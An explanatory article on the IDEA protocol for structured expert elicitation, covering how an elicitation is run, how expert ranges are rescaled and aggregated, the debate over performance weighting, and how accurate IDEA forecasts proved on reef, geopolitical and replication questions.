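# The IDEA protocol for structured expert elicitation

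## What is the IDEA protocol, and how is an elicitation run?

The IDEA protocol is a procedure for getting numerical estimates and probabilities from a group of experts when data are missing. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Each expert researches the questions and answers them privately, sees the others' answers, discusses the differences with them, and then answers privately again. An analyst uses a formula to combine the second set of answers. The ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed the procedure, at first for decisions about pests and diseases that might enter Australia. Others have since used it in conservation, defence procurement, food policy and clinical trials.

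Agencies often have to estimate how likely a pest is to arrive, or how fast a koala population is shrinking, when no data exist or could be collected in time. They usually consult the most respected specialist available, or bring several together to talk. Hemming and Burgman, in *Who to Trust?*, call reliance on a single expert "a terrible idea", because years of experience, recommendations from peers and self-ratings do not predict how well people answer uncertain questions. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's guidelines for assessing extinction risk still let one expert's opinion determine how uncertain an estimate is, according to Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. When the organisation wants a group judgement, it asks for consensus but gives little advice on how to reach it.

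Structured expert elicitation instead collects expert judgements by a fixed, documented procedure, so that others can check them as they would check data. Definitions differ slightly. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report for the health-economics society ISPOR, require the team to fix the protocol beforehand and expect it to produce probability distributions. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, ask for more than one expert, no unstructured group discussion, and questions whose answers could in principle be verified. This last condition excludes value judgements, so a panel can be asked how many koalas will be alive in ten years, but not whether that number is acceptable.

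### Pooling judgements, and the debt to Delphi

A team that consults several experts usually needs to combine their judgements into one answer. One way is behavioural aggregation, in which the experts discuss the question until they agree. In the best-known version, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first give individual judgements, and a trained facilitator then leads them towards a single shared distribution. Soares and colleagues explain that if the experts do not reach agreement on their own, they consider how a rational impartial observer would describe the group's views. Discussion lets experts correct each other's mistakes, but a senior or merely confident member can sway the others, and nobody can rerun the discussion to check whether it would give the same result.

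Mathematical aggregation combines experts' judgements with a rule, such as a plain average or, in Roger Cooke's Classical Model, an average that gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Anyone can recompute the result. But in the Classical Model, as Hanea and colleagues describe it, experts never learn what the others thought or get a chance to change their minds, so if one of them misreads the question, the error goes into the average.

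The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation, was an early attempt to get the benefits of a group without its pressures. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) presented it as a way to reach the most reliable consensus of a group of experts, through a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) listed its basic features: answers are anonymous, the group sees a statistical summary before each new round, and a statistical score represents the group's opinion. He also reported that in most cases the answers drew closer together from round to round. This convergence is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, since people who see an average may drift towards it whether or not it is right.

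Burgman's group kept the anonymous estimates, the feedback and the second try, but changed the step between the two estimates. Experts see every individual answer along with the summary, and they discuss their reasons openly. Nobody steers them towards agreement, and the second estimate is as private as the first. RAND's experiments in the late 1960s, with students answering almanac questions, had found that face-to-face discussion made group estimates worse more often than better. The reasoning behind IDEA is that discussion is harmful when it comes before people have formed a view, or when they must agree at the end, but can help between two private estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, the 2018 manual for practitioners by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, cites evidence that adding a single discussion stage to a standard Delphi process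 makes answers more accurate. But discussion also makes the experts' answers depend on one another, and Hanea and colleagues find little evidence, for expert groups estimating uncertainty, on how this drawback compares with the benefit.

### Origins

The protocol grew out of Australian Government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. The University of Melbourne hosts the government's research centre for such questions, which began in March 2006 as the Australian Centre of Excellence for Risk Analysis (ACERA). According to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Centre of excellence for biosecurity risk analysis*, the centre took its present name, the Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis (CEBRA), on 1 July 2013, when New Zealand joined.

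Parts of the IDEA protocol were published before the protocol itself. In 2010 Speirs-Bridge and colleagues published a way of asking experts for ranges that reduced their overconfidence. In 2011 Burgman and colleagues found that nobody could identify the reliable conservation experts in advance, and that a diverse group working through a modified Delphi process gave better judgements. In 2012 McBride and colleagues showed that such a process could be run by email with experts around the world. From 2011 the Melbourne researchers also tried the full sequence in a political forecasting tournament set up by a US intelligence research agency. Burgman introduced the protocol in his 2015 book *Trusting Judgements*, and Hanea, McBride and colleagues presented it to forecasting researchers under its present name in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (2017). Victoria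 Hemming, Burgman, Anca Hanea, Marissa McBride and Bonnie Wintle then wrote the practical guide, which gave the first detailed instructions.

### The procedure, step by step

Hemming and colleagues wrote their guide for people with modest budgets, and its main description assumes that experts answer remotely. They allow two weeks to four months for preparation, depending on how well the team has already defined its questions. The elicitation then takes two to six weeks for one group answering at most 20 to 30 questions.

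The elicitation team includes a problem owner, who needs the numbers, and a coordinator, who manages the schedule, paperwork and contact with experts. A facilitator runs the discussion, and an analyst cleans and combines the answers. One person can do several of these jobs if there is no conflict of interest, though Hanea and colleagues prefer a facilitator and an analyst who are neutral about the decision. Everyone on the team should know the common failures of judgement, such as overconfidence and anchoring (staying too close to the first number one sees), because a careless team can introduce them through its questions.

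Each question in an IDEA elicitation has to specify the place, time, units and method of measurement, so that all the experts estimate the same quantity. The guide's worked example is about crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on Rib Reef in the Great Barrier Reef. The same question appears in the 2018 reef trial by Hemming and colleagues, and its wording there is a good model. Experts estimated the average density of starfish that the Australian Institute of Marine Science would detect on the reef in 2016 per two-minute manta tow, a survey in which a boat pulls an observer along the reef.

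At least two subject specialists, preferably from outside the expert group, then read the draft for ambiguity and bias, and the problem owner checks that the answers would serve the decision. Review can miss problems. In the trial, the agencies that collect the reef data had checked all 14 questions, but two turned out to be ambiguous once the first answers came in.

The guide sets a limit of 15 to 20 questions for a day of face-to-face work, to avoid tiring the experts. This is a rule of thumb, and Hanea and colleagues know of no study that has measured how the number of questions affects the answers. The team can send out a longer list in parts over weeks or months, or recruit more people and divide the questions between groups. The guide also advises holding back background data until after Round 1, in which the experts make their first private estimates. Experts anchor on figures in the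 briefing, even irrelevant ones, and if they all anchor on the same figure, the whole group's estimates shift.

Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 20 experts, whose main qualification is that they can understand the questions. Past performance on similar questions would be a better basis for selection, but teams rarely have that information, and credentials are a poor substitute. The guide therefore emphasizes variety in age, gender, cultural background, education and specialism, in the hope that people who differ in these ways also think differently. Relying on a field's own view of who counts as an expert is likely to produce a less varied group. When participants in the reef trial named people they regarded as experts, they named 85 men and 37 women.

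The group size partly allows for dropouts. According to the guide's reading of the research, a group gains little beyond 6 to 12 members. Hanea and colleagues, including Hemming, later gave the current advice across protocols as 4 to 10 members, plus a few extra to cover dropouts. The extras matter because many people can drop out. For the reef trial, the researchers invited 305 people, of whom 101 returned consent forms, 76 completed Round 1 and 58 remained for Round 2.

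Before the experts answer any questions, the team brings them together for an inception meeting, usually by teleconference. The guide treats this meeting as vital, more so than a later workshop. Many experts distrust the exercise or dislike putting numbers on their opinions, and the guide advises acknowledging this openly and explaining that the data do not exist. The team also tells participants that, until the discussion phase, they may consult any source and talk to anyone except each other.

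In Round 1, experts get about two weeks to answer, and the coordinator should allow another week or two for stragglers. For a quantity, each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a figure for how confident they are that the range contains the true value. They work alone so that their first answers are independent.

**Cleaning and graphing.** Raw answers nearly always contain slips, such as a number in the wrong box, kilograms instead of tonnes, or a proportion instead of a percentage. In the starfish example, one participant had entered a lower bound above the upper one. The analyst asks the expert about anything that looks like a mistake and rescales the ranges to a common level of confidence, usually 80% or 90%. The analyst then graphs the answers to each question, showing every expert under a codename, along with the group average. The guide recommends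 keeping strange answers unless they are plainly impossible, so that the group can find out why someone gave them.

**Discussion.** The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to share evidence and reveal where people have understood the question differently. Email costs little and lets everyone take part, but engagement tends to drop and some threads never reach a conclusion. Workshops lead to greater acceptance of the result but cost far more. It is unclear how much the facilitator's skill matters, because Hanea and colleagues found no study of it in this setting.

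**Round 2.** Experts privately answer the same questions again. They may keep their first answers, and many largely do. Hanea and colleagues report that people keep their initial judgements unless they hear a good reason to change them. The analyst leaves out anyone who dropped out after Round 1 and combines the remaining experts' answers, in most applications by simple averaging.

**Sign-off and reporting.** The experts see the final figures and approve them. The report should then give the individual Round 2 estimates next to the combined one, because an average can hide an even split among the experts. A record of every step accompanies the report so that an outsider can review the work.

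The reef trial, which was run entirely remotely, took five weeks, not counting recruitment. It began with a teleconference on 1 March 2016, and the questions went out straight afterwards. Participants received their graphs on 18 March and sent in comments for ten days, while the facilitator circulated a daily digest. They received blank forms on 30 March and had to return them by 4 April.

### What happened to the starfish

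In the guide's example, the group's mean best estimate in Round 1 was 10.16 starfish per tow. After the discussion, three people revised their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32. The survey later found 0.14 starfish per tow.

Most of the fall from 10.16 to 0.32 after discussion came from correcting a weakness of the arithmetic mean, which a single extreme answer can distort. The graph of Round 1 answers shows that everyone except LouLou had already answered 0.50 or less, so one extreme value produced nearly all of the 10.16 (in a group of ten, a single answer of about 100 would do it). The median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, would have been no higher than 0.50 before the discussion. Using a different formula would therefore have avoided the problem without taking any more of the experts' time.

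Asking participants about their answers still has some value, because a median ignores an outlying answer whether the person made a mistake or knows something the others don't, and only a conversation can tell which. In the reef trial, one group's comments on the same starfish question included examples of both errors and reasoning. One participant wrote that an answer of 60 had been a mistake and that the best value was 0.6. Another had placed Rib Reef closer to Innisfail than to Townsville, and lowered a best guess to 4 after checking the location, though this was still far too high. A third argued from the previous year's count of 0.05 per tow that numbers would rise, but by no more than ten times. No one could have seen the first two participants' errors from the numbers alone.

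The Australian Institute of Marine Science regards 0.22 starfish per tow as the start of an outbreak. The group's final combined estimate of 0.32 was above that threshold, but the true figure was below it, so a manager who read only the average would have prepared for an outbreak that was not happening.

### How teams run it now

Much of the work in an elicitation is clerical. Between rounds, somebody has to collect spreadsheets, fix errors, draw graphs and compile comments, and in a face-to-face workshop they may have only a 15-minute coffee break to do it. Courtney Jones, Geange and colleagues (2023), in *IDEAcology*, describe a web platform, free in its standard form, that automates most of this work. Experts enter their bounds before their best estimate, and the software rejects a best estimate outside the bounds. It then displays everyone's answers side by side under user numbers, with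 their written reasons. In Round 2, experts must re-enter their figures, even if they change nothing, and explain why they did or did not change them. This requirement is sensible because people hold firmly to their first answers.

The platform produces only simple averages. A team that wants to weight experts by past performance must export the data and use other software. Courtney Jones and colleagues list better accuracy among its advantages, but their only evidence for the platform itself is favourable comments from test users. They do not present a comparison of estimates made with and without it.

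The most recent instructions, *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), are for researchers planning clinical trials in rare diseases, where patients are too few for conventional statistics. One trial cited in the primer would have needed 513 patients by the standard calculation but expected to recruit 40. Researchers can instead use expert elicitation to produce a prior distribution, which describes what experts believe about the treatment before the trial, and then use Bayesian analysis to update it with whatever data the trial yields.

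They chose IDEA for practical reasons. In their view, SHELF requires a face-to-face meeting, which is expensive when the specialists live in different countries. Cooke's method requires test questions with known answers, and hardly anything is known about a rare disease. They do not claim that IDEA is more accurate, and say they had too little data to compare the protocols' accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues recommend a live video workshop instead of weeks of email, and have used this format for two trials in more common conditions. The team registers its plan publicly in advance. At the workshop, experts practise on a question such as tomorrow's noon temperature, then enter their Round 1 answers in an online tool that draws the distribution those answers imply. Next, they see anonymous plots of everyone's estimates, discuss them, and answer again in Round 2. Jiang and colleagues have found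 that fifteen minutes of discussion is generally enough for two quantities. They repeat the workshop on several dates so that busy clinicians can attend one, but experts in different sessions don't hear each other's reasons.

The primer also departs from some of the 2018 advice. To save time, the team sends experts a dossier of published evidence before the session, whereas the guide recommends withholding background material until after Round 1 to avoid anchoring. The online tool can also show experts how many patients' worth of data their answers are equivalent to, and the team advises them to adjust their estimates if the prior would otherwise outweigh the trial data. This protects the analysis from overconfident experts, but the final range may be wider than the one the expert believes.

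## How are experts asked for uncertainty, and how are their answers combined?

A decision-maker can't tell from a best estimate alone how wrong it could be, so IDEA experts also give a range. People tend to make these ranges too narrow, and Burgman's group chose the wording and order of the questions partly to counteract this.

### Four questions about a quantity

To estimate a quantity, experts answer four questions in a fixed order. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues word them roughly as follows in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*: Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value? Realistically, what is the highest plausible value? Realistically, what is your best estimate? How confident are you that your range contains the true value?

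The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage people from giving limits too wide to be useful, such as 0% and 100%. In the practical guide, Hemming and colleagues advise restricting the confidence figure to between 50% and 100%. A figure of 40% would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range, and experts who give such a figure rarely mean that.

Experts give their bounds before their best estimate because they might otherwise anchor on the estimate and set the bounds too close to it. Thinking about the extremes first should also remind them of evidence they would have overlooked. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested the order in three online experiments with 550 members of the public (*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*). Participants could not look up the answers to two-thirds of the questions, such as what percentage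 of other respondents had petted a cat in the last three days. The average error was about 20 percentage points when the bounds came first and about 22 when the best estimate came first. Only one of nine comparisons was statistically significant, and Mandel and colleagues are sceptical of the method. But all nine differences favoured giving the bounds first, and the pooled effect was small but distinguishable from zero (a standardised difference of 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.117 to 0.453). The order made no detectable difference to the width of the ranges or to how often they contained the truth, so the experiments do not support the worry about anchoring. Still, a team that needs the bounds anyway loses nothing by asking for them first.

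Letting experts choose their own confidence level has somewhat better support. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) reported three studies in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. In two of them, groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease. In the other, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, so the experts were overconfident by 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

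That was much better than in earlier research, but the earlier studies used different participants and questions. In their last two studies, Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues also compared the four-step format with a three-point one, in which the researcher fixes the confidence level and the expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. The four-step format reduced overconfidence, with a medium standardised effect of 0.61. But the two studies had only 58 participants, and the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

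### Rescaling the ranges

When experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges aren't directly comparable. The analyst therefore converts them all to one level with two formulas:

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Each expert gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. The analyst then converts the range to the confidence level they want. Suppose an expert gives a range of 20 to 100 with a best estimate of 50, and is 60% confident in the range. To convert it to 80%, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each bound by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower bound becomes 50 − 30 × 1.33, or about 10, and the upper bound becomes 50 + 50 × 1.33, or about 117. If a converted bound is impossible, such as a negative number of animals, the analyst replaces it with the nearest possible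 value.

The formulas are exact only if the range widens in direct proportion to confidence, as it would if the expert spread their belief evenly across each side of the best estimate. In the example, the expert would then be certain that the value lies between 0 and 133. Most people's beliefs probably tail off more gradually. With a bell-shaped distribution, stretching a 60% interval to 80% would require multiplying its width by 1.52, so the linear rule makes stretched intervals too narrow.

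Hemming and colleagues defend the rule as easy to explain and good enough for the graphs that experts discuss. In their experience, fitting a proper distribution makes little visible difference. Experts who dislike their converted range can change it in Round 2, but the analyst converts the Round 2 answers the same way, so any error from the conversion also affects the final estimate.

### Three questions about a single event

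For a single event, experts use a three-step format, giving a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of its probability. One question in the forecasting tournament, for example, was whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. The format leaves out the confidence question because experts would have to estimate the probability that a probability lies within a range, which people find very hard.

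But the meaning of the bounds isn't obvious. If an expert puts the chance of Öcalan's release at between 10% and 30%, neither his release nor his continued imprisonment can show whether the "true" probability was in that range. The difficulty is smaller when the probability is a frequency, such as the share of shipments that carry a pest, because someone could in principle measure it by counting shipments.

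Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that critics can object that the bounds lack a clear definition. They reply that many researchers ask for bounds mainly to make experts think harder about the best estimate, though they say this needs more research. The small benefit in Mandel and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this reply, but those experiments did not involve forecasts of single events.

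### Averaging bounds or pooling distributions

Most IDEA teams combine answers about quantities by quantile averaging. The analyst averages the experts' lower bounds, best estimates and upper bounds separately. Hemming and colleagues recommend this method because it is quick, participants understand it, and the analyst doesn't have to assume a probability distribution for each expert's beliefs.

A weakness of quantile averaging is that disagreement between experts adds nothing to the stated uncertainty. If one expert's interval is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100, the averaged interval is 45 to 55, a range that neither expert believes. Its width is always the average of the individual widths, here 10, however far apart the experts are.

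A linear pool averages the experts' probabilities rather than their quantiles. Each expert contributes half of the combined probability, so most of it lies between 0 and 10 or between 90 and 100. This keeps both views, but the combined 90% interval runs from just above 0 to just below 100, which may be too wide to be useful. The analyst also needs a full distribution from each expert. Quantile averaging may be reasonable if the experts are reading the same noisy evidence and differ by chance, but it is hard to defend if they hold rival theories and one of them must be wrong.

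### How the Classical Model sets weights

Both methods can give every expert equal weight. Cooke's Classical Model instead uses a linear pool weighted by the experts' scores on test questions, usually 10 to 15 of them, called calibration questions. Each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every calibration question and for every question the team wants answered. The 5th percentile is the value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below.

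The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The analyst counts the actual shares and measures how far they are from the expected ones:

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

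N is the number of questions, each s is an actual share, and each p is the corresponding expected share. A chi-square test with three degrees of freedom converts the result to a p-value, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy. This p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were right, so a higher value is better. Analysts often treat experts who score below 0.05 as statistically inaccurate.

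With ten questions, this test is lenient in some cases and harsh in others. An expert whose 90% intervals missed the truth four times, twice on each side, would pass with a score of about 0.10 if the other six true values were split evenly around the expert's medians. Hemming and colleagues describe an imaginary expert who fails even though their median is exactly right on nine of the ten questions. The scoring rule puts an exact hit in the bin below the median, so that bin holds far more answers than it should.

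The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is, compared with one spread evenly over the background range for the question. It doesn't depend on the true answer. The expert's weight is statistical accuracy multiplied by information, so experts can't reliably gain weight by giving very wide or very narrow intervals. In practice, statistical accuracy affects the weight more, because it often differs between experts by a factor of thousands, while even a twofold difference in information is notable.

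In the optimised versions, the analyst also gives zero weight to experts below an accuracy cutoff, choosing the cutoff that makes the group's combined score highest. This can leave one or two people with all the weight. An expert's global weight is the same for every question, while item weights vary with how informative the expert's answer to each question is.

### A comparison on the reef panels

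Hemming and colleagues applied these methods to the Great Barrier Reef trial, in which eight groups answered 13 usable questions. They converted the answers to 90% intervals and treated the best estimates as medians, although participants had not been asked for medians. The table gives the median result across the eight groups. The combined score is statistical accuracy multiplied by information.

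| Method | Combined score | Statistical accuracy | 90% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 0.14 | 0.10 | 77% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.41 | 0.36 | 85% |
| Linear pool, optimised global weights | 0.50 | 0.36 | 85% |
| Linear pool, optimised item weights | 0.60 | 0.36 | 85% |

The difference between 77% and 85% is one question out of 13. Some misses were also artefacts, because two questions involved counts with zeros, which the Classical Model cannot handle directly, and a true value equal to an expert's lower bound counted as a miss. After Hemming and colleagues corrected for this, the equal-weight linear pool reached the expected 90%, but quantile averaging stayed at 76%. The intervals from quantile averaging were much narrower, covering about a quarter of the range of all participants' answers, compared with 42% for the equal-weight pool.

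Performance weights did not improve statistical accuracy over equal weights here. They raised the combined score because they narrowed the intervals by about 10% of the range of all answers. This gain may be overstated, because Hemming and colleagues scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. In some groups, the best estimates from the optimised weights were less accurate than those of the median individual.

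### The dispute over weights

Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether performance weights help on new questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews the early tests. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and checked the prediction for the missing one. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across a set of 28 studies, but not across a set of 40.

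Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the record shows equal numbers of heads and tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and the group forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the group's forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%. Removing a head has the reverse effect, so the weights always shift away from the expert who gave the missing result the higher probability.

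In a 2015 exchange in *Risk Analysis*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued against giving experts different weights in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. Cooke (2015) objected in a reply with the same title that they had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experimental evidence could settle whether weighting is useful.

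Colson and Cooke then used data from 33 professional studies from between 2006 and March 2015. When they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 32 studies. For a fairer test, they set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting then did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. With 40 earlier studies added, and a slightly different index that averages over all sizes of split, it did better in 54 of 73.

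This is good evidence that weighting usually improves the combined score, but the improvement is smaller than in the original scores. The typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 on the questions that set the weights to 1.4 on new ones. This smaller advantage came entirely from information, which was about twice as high as with equal weights. Statistical accuracy was only about three-quarters as high, so a team that mainly wants to avoid surprises could choose equal weights. Weighting worked best when the panel had at least one statistically accurate expert. In one study, on San Diego, it did worse than equal weighting however many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights.

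They found quantile averaging much harder to defend. It failed the statistical accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies, and they write that "unwary practitioners" still use it and that scientific journals publish arguments for it. Those studies did not use IDEA's question format or its discussion between rounds, but the reef results are consistent with this finding. If a team lacks the resources for calibration questions and needs a trustworthy range, an equal-weight linear pool looks like the safer default, provided that the experts know how the analyst will interpret their bounds.

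Good calibration questions are hard to write. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the reef whose answers would be known within three to six months, even though agencies monitor it closely. Experts working remotely may look up answers that already exist. Some teams use calibration questions despite the extra work. In a project for Food Standards Australia New Zealand (2024), University of Melbourne researchers combined IDEA's two rounds and discussion with the Classical Model's calibration questions.

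### Weighting without calibration questions

Calibration questions are even less practical for single events, because one yes-or-no outcome reveals little about whether 70% was a good forecast, and the analyst needs far more questions to tell skill from luck. Hanea and colleagues therefore compared 21 ways of combining probabilities without calibration questions. Many of these give more weight to experts who show possible signs of good judgement, such as narrow ranges, precise numbers (63% instead of 65%), longer comments, more distinct reasons, or a willingness to change their minds after discussion.

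They tested the methods on 25 research claims whose replication results were known, 155 geopolitical questions answered by IDEA groups, and 304 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a rival team in the same tournament. Not every method could be used on every dataset. The differences between methods were small. Within any dataset, the best and worst methods differed by at most 0.04 on the Brier score, a measure of error in which 0 is perfect.

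The method that performed most consistently takes the unweighted average of the experts' forecasts and moves it away from 50%, on the theory that averaging makes a group's forecasts too cautious. With the setting used for the research claims, an average of 60% becomes 77%, and 70% becomes 94%. But Hanea and colleagues had tuned the setting on the same data they used to test it, an advantage that a team forecasting unknown outcomes would not have. The method also depends on the group usually being on the right side of 50%, as these groups were more than 84% of the time, and it would make errors worse on questions that mislead most experts.

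The simple average and the median were often among the weakest methods. Methods that gave more weight to narrower ranges did fairly well, and included four of the five with the lowest Brier scores on the research claims. Hanea and colleagues consider this inconclusive, but it gives some reason to ask for bounds on the probability of a one-off event, even if nobody can say exactly what the bounds mean. Treating the bounds as 5th and 95th percentiles and pooling the resulting distributions gave mediocre results, perhaps because nobody had told the experts to think of them that way.

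## How accurate are its estimates when the answers become known?

Researchers have checked IDEA estimates against the actual answers in three large projects, which covered the state of a coral reef, world politics, and whether published findings can be replicated. Averaging several people's answers generally improved accuracy. It is harder to tell whether discussion did, because the main studies had no comparison group that answered twice without talking.

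### Forecasts about the reef

In the Great Barrier Reef trial, Hemming and colleagues asked participants to estimate 14 quantities that agencies would measure over the following months. Half were biological, such as the commercial catch of coral trout, and half were physical, such as wind speed. The researchers randomly split the 76 people who completed Round 1 into eight groups of nine or ten. By Round 2, 58 people remained, in groups of five to nine. The researchers could score only 13 of the questions because the method for recording stranded turtles changed partway through.

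To compare errors measured in tonnes with errors measured in degrees, Hemming and colleagues rescaled each question so that the lowest best estimate anyone gave became 0 and the highest became 1. They then added 1 to both the rescaled estimate and the rescaled true value, and took the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, ignoring its sign. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible answer about 0.3. This stops one wild answer from dominating a person's average, but the wild answer also widens the question's range, which makes everyone else's errors look smaller. With the mistaken answer of 60 starfish per tow included, an estimate of 0.5 scores almost as well as the true value of 0.14.

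Credentials did little to predict who would do well. Academic title, age, employer and experience advising on the reef made no clear difference to Round 1 scores. Self-rated expertise was almost unrelated to accuracy in all five subject areas. People who had published at least one paper or technical report gave better calibrated ranges than those who hadn't, but publishing more made no further difference. The clearest difference was between women and men. Women's 80% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's. Women also gave somewhat wider ranges. This fits earlier research on male overconfidence, but Hemming and colleagues tested many characteristics, so the size of the gap may be partly due to chance.

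Before any discussion, averaging alone gave the median group an error of 0.032, compared with 0.042 for the median individual. Groups also varied much less than individuals, which is useful when nobody can identify the best individual beforehand. After discussion, the median group error fell to 0.027, an improvement about half as large as that from averaging.

The groups' 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time in Round 1 and 77% in Round 2, although the intervals did not become wider. The difference is one question out of 13. The Round 2 rate is close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration, but 13 questions are too few to measure calibration precisely.

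Participants changed a median of only three best estimates each. Individuals moved closer to the truth on a median of 67% of the questions they revised (95% confidence interval 55% to 79%). For the groups' averages the figure was 52% (44% to 60%), which is not clearly better than chance. Group accuracy still improved because the changes toward the truth were larger than the changes away from it. Six groups reduced their error by a median of 0.003, and two increased theirs by 0.001. Some of the largest individual corrections came from people who had misread a question, so the second round may be better at correcting blunders than at refining sensible estimates.

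Hemming and colleagues also averaged the estimates of all 58 people who had completed both rounds. In neither round was this average more accurate than the average small group. The participants had discussed the questions in separate groups before Round 2, so a single discussion among all 58 might have changed that round's result, but Round 1 came before any discussion. For questions like these, a team seems to gain little by recruiting many more people than one ordinary group needs.

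### Forecasts about world politics

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament that the Melbourne researchers joined in 2011. Over four years, five university teams forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues (2018) analysed the IDEA forecasts in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Their data covered 150 participants, from self-taught amateurs to intelligence analysts, who worked in groups of about ten. Together the participants answered 155 questions, though no one answered more than 96.

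The tournament used the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for the two possible outcomes. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.50.

Hanea and colleagues reported in their 2017 article on the tournament that IDEA performed well against both an equally weighted average of forecasts and a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. The Good Judgment Project won the tournament, with a far larger pool of forecasters. Like IDEA participants, they discussed their reasoning, but they did not get formal feedback on each other's first estimates.

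From the third year, the Melbourne team grouped the previous year's best performers into "super-groups" without telling them. These groups beat the ordinary ones each year, but the differences were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that forecasting skill lasts, though it agrees with the Good Judgment Project's much larger test of the same idea. Confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy, since among the 53 people who had answered at least 20 questions, those who gave narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate.

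Most participants had better average Brier scores after discussion than before. Those who wrote more comments, or shared and viewed more material, also had better scores, which Hanea and colleagues take as support for discussion. But well-informed and diligent people probably post more and forecast better anyway. A more telling test would be whether active participants improved more between rounds, but the reported correlation is only with their accuracy. Participants' ranges also narrowed after discussion, regardless of how active they had been. Hanea and colleagues suspect that this came from seeing other people's ranges rather than from talking.

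### The missing control group

The reef and tournament researchers both acknowledge that they had no control group, so the improvement in Round 2 has at least three other possible explanations.

People may do better on a second attempt just because they think again. They may also learn from the graph of everyone's answers without any discussion, for instance by rereading the question after seeing that their figure is a hundred times everyone else's. Reef participants said the graphs were particularly useful for this. New information may also come out between attempts. The first reports of coral bleaching in 2016 appeared towards the end of Round 1, and by the end of the discussion bleaching was in the news almost daily. Participants generally raised their estimates of how many reefs would bleach.

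To separate these effects, researchers would need one group that answered twice with no contact and another whose members saw each other's answers but couldn't discuss them. The second group would be close to an ordinary Delphi panel. Without that group, researchers can't tell from either dataset whether open discussion, the main thing IDEA adds to Delphi, is worth the time it takes.

### Predicting which studies replicate

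The largest use of IDEA has been to forecast whether studies will replicate. Researchers replicate a study by testing the same claim on new data, and in this work a replication succeeds if the effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Replications are slow and expensive, so good forecasts could help funders decide which claims most need one.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) to develop automated forecasts of this kind. DARPA also paid two teams to collect human forecasts as a benchmark. The repliCATS team, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, used IDEA, while Replication Markets used prediction markets and surveys with rewards for accuracy.

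*Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) describes how repliCATS adapted the protocol. Participants read a summary of one claim, with the original paper available, and used the three-step format to estimate the probability that the claim would replicate. They also wrote down their reasons and answered separate questions, such as whether the claim was plausible, so that their opinion of the paper would be less likely to influence the forecast. In workshops, the two rounds and the discussion together took just under half an hour per claim. Online participants in distant time zones could only exchange comments over several days, which weakened the discussion.

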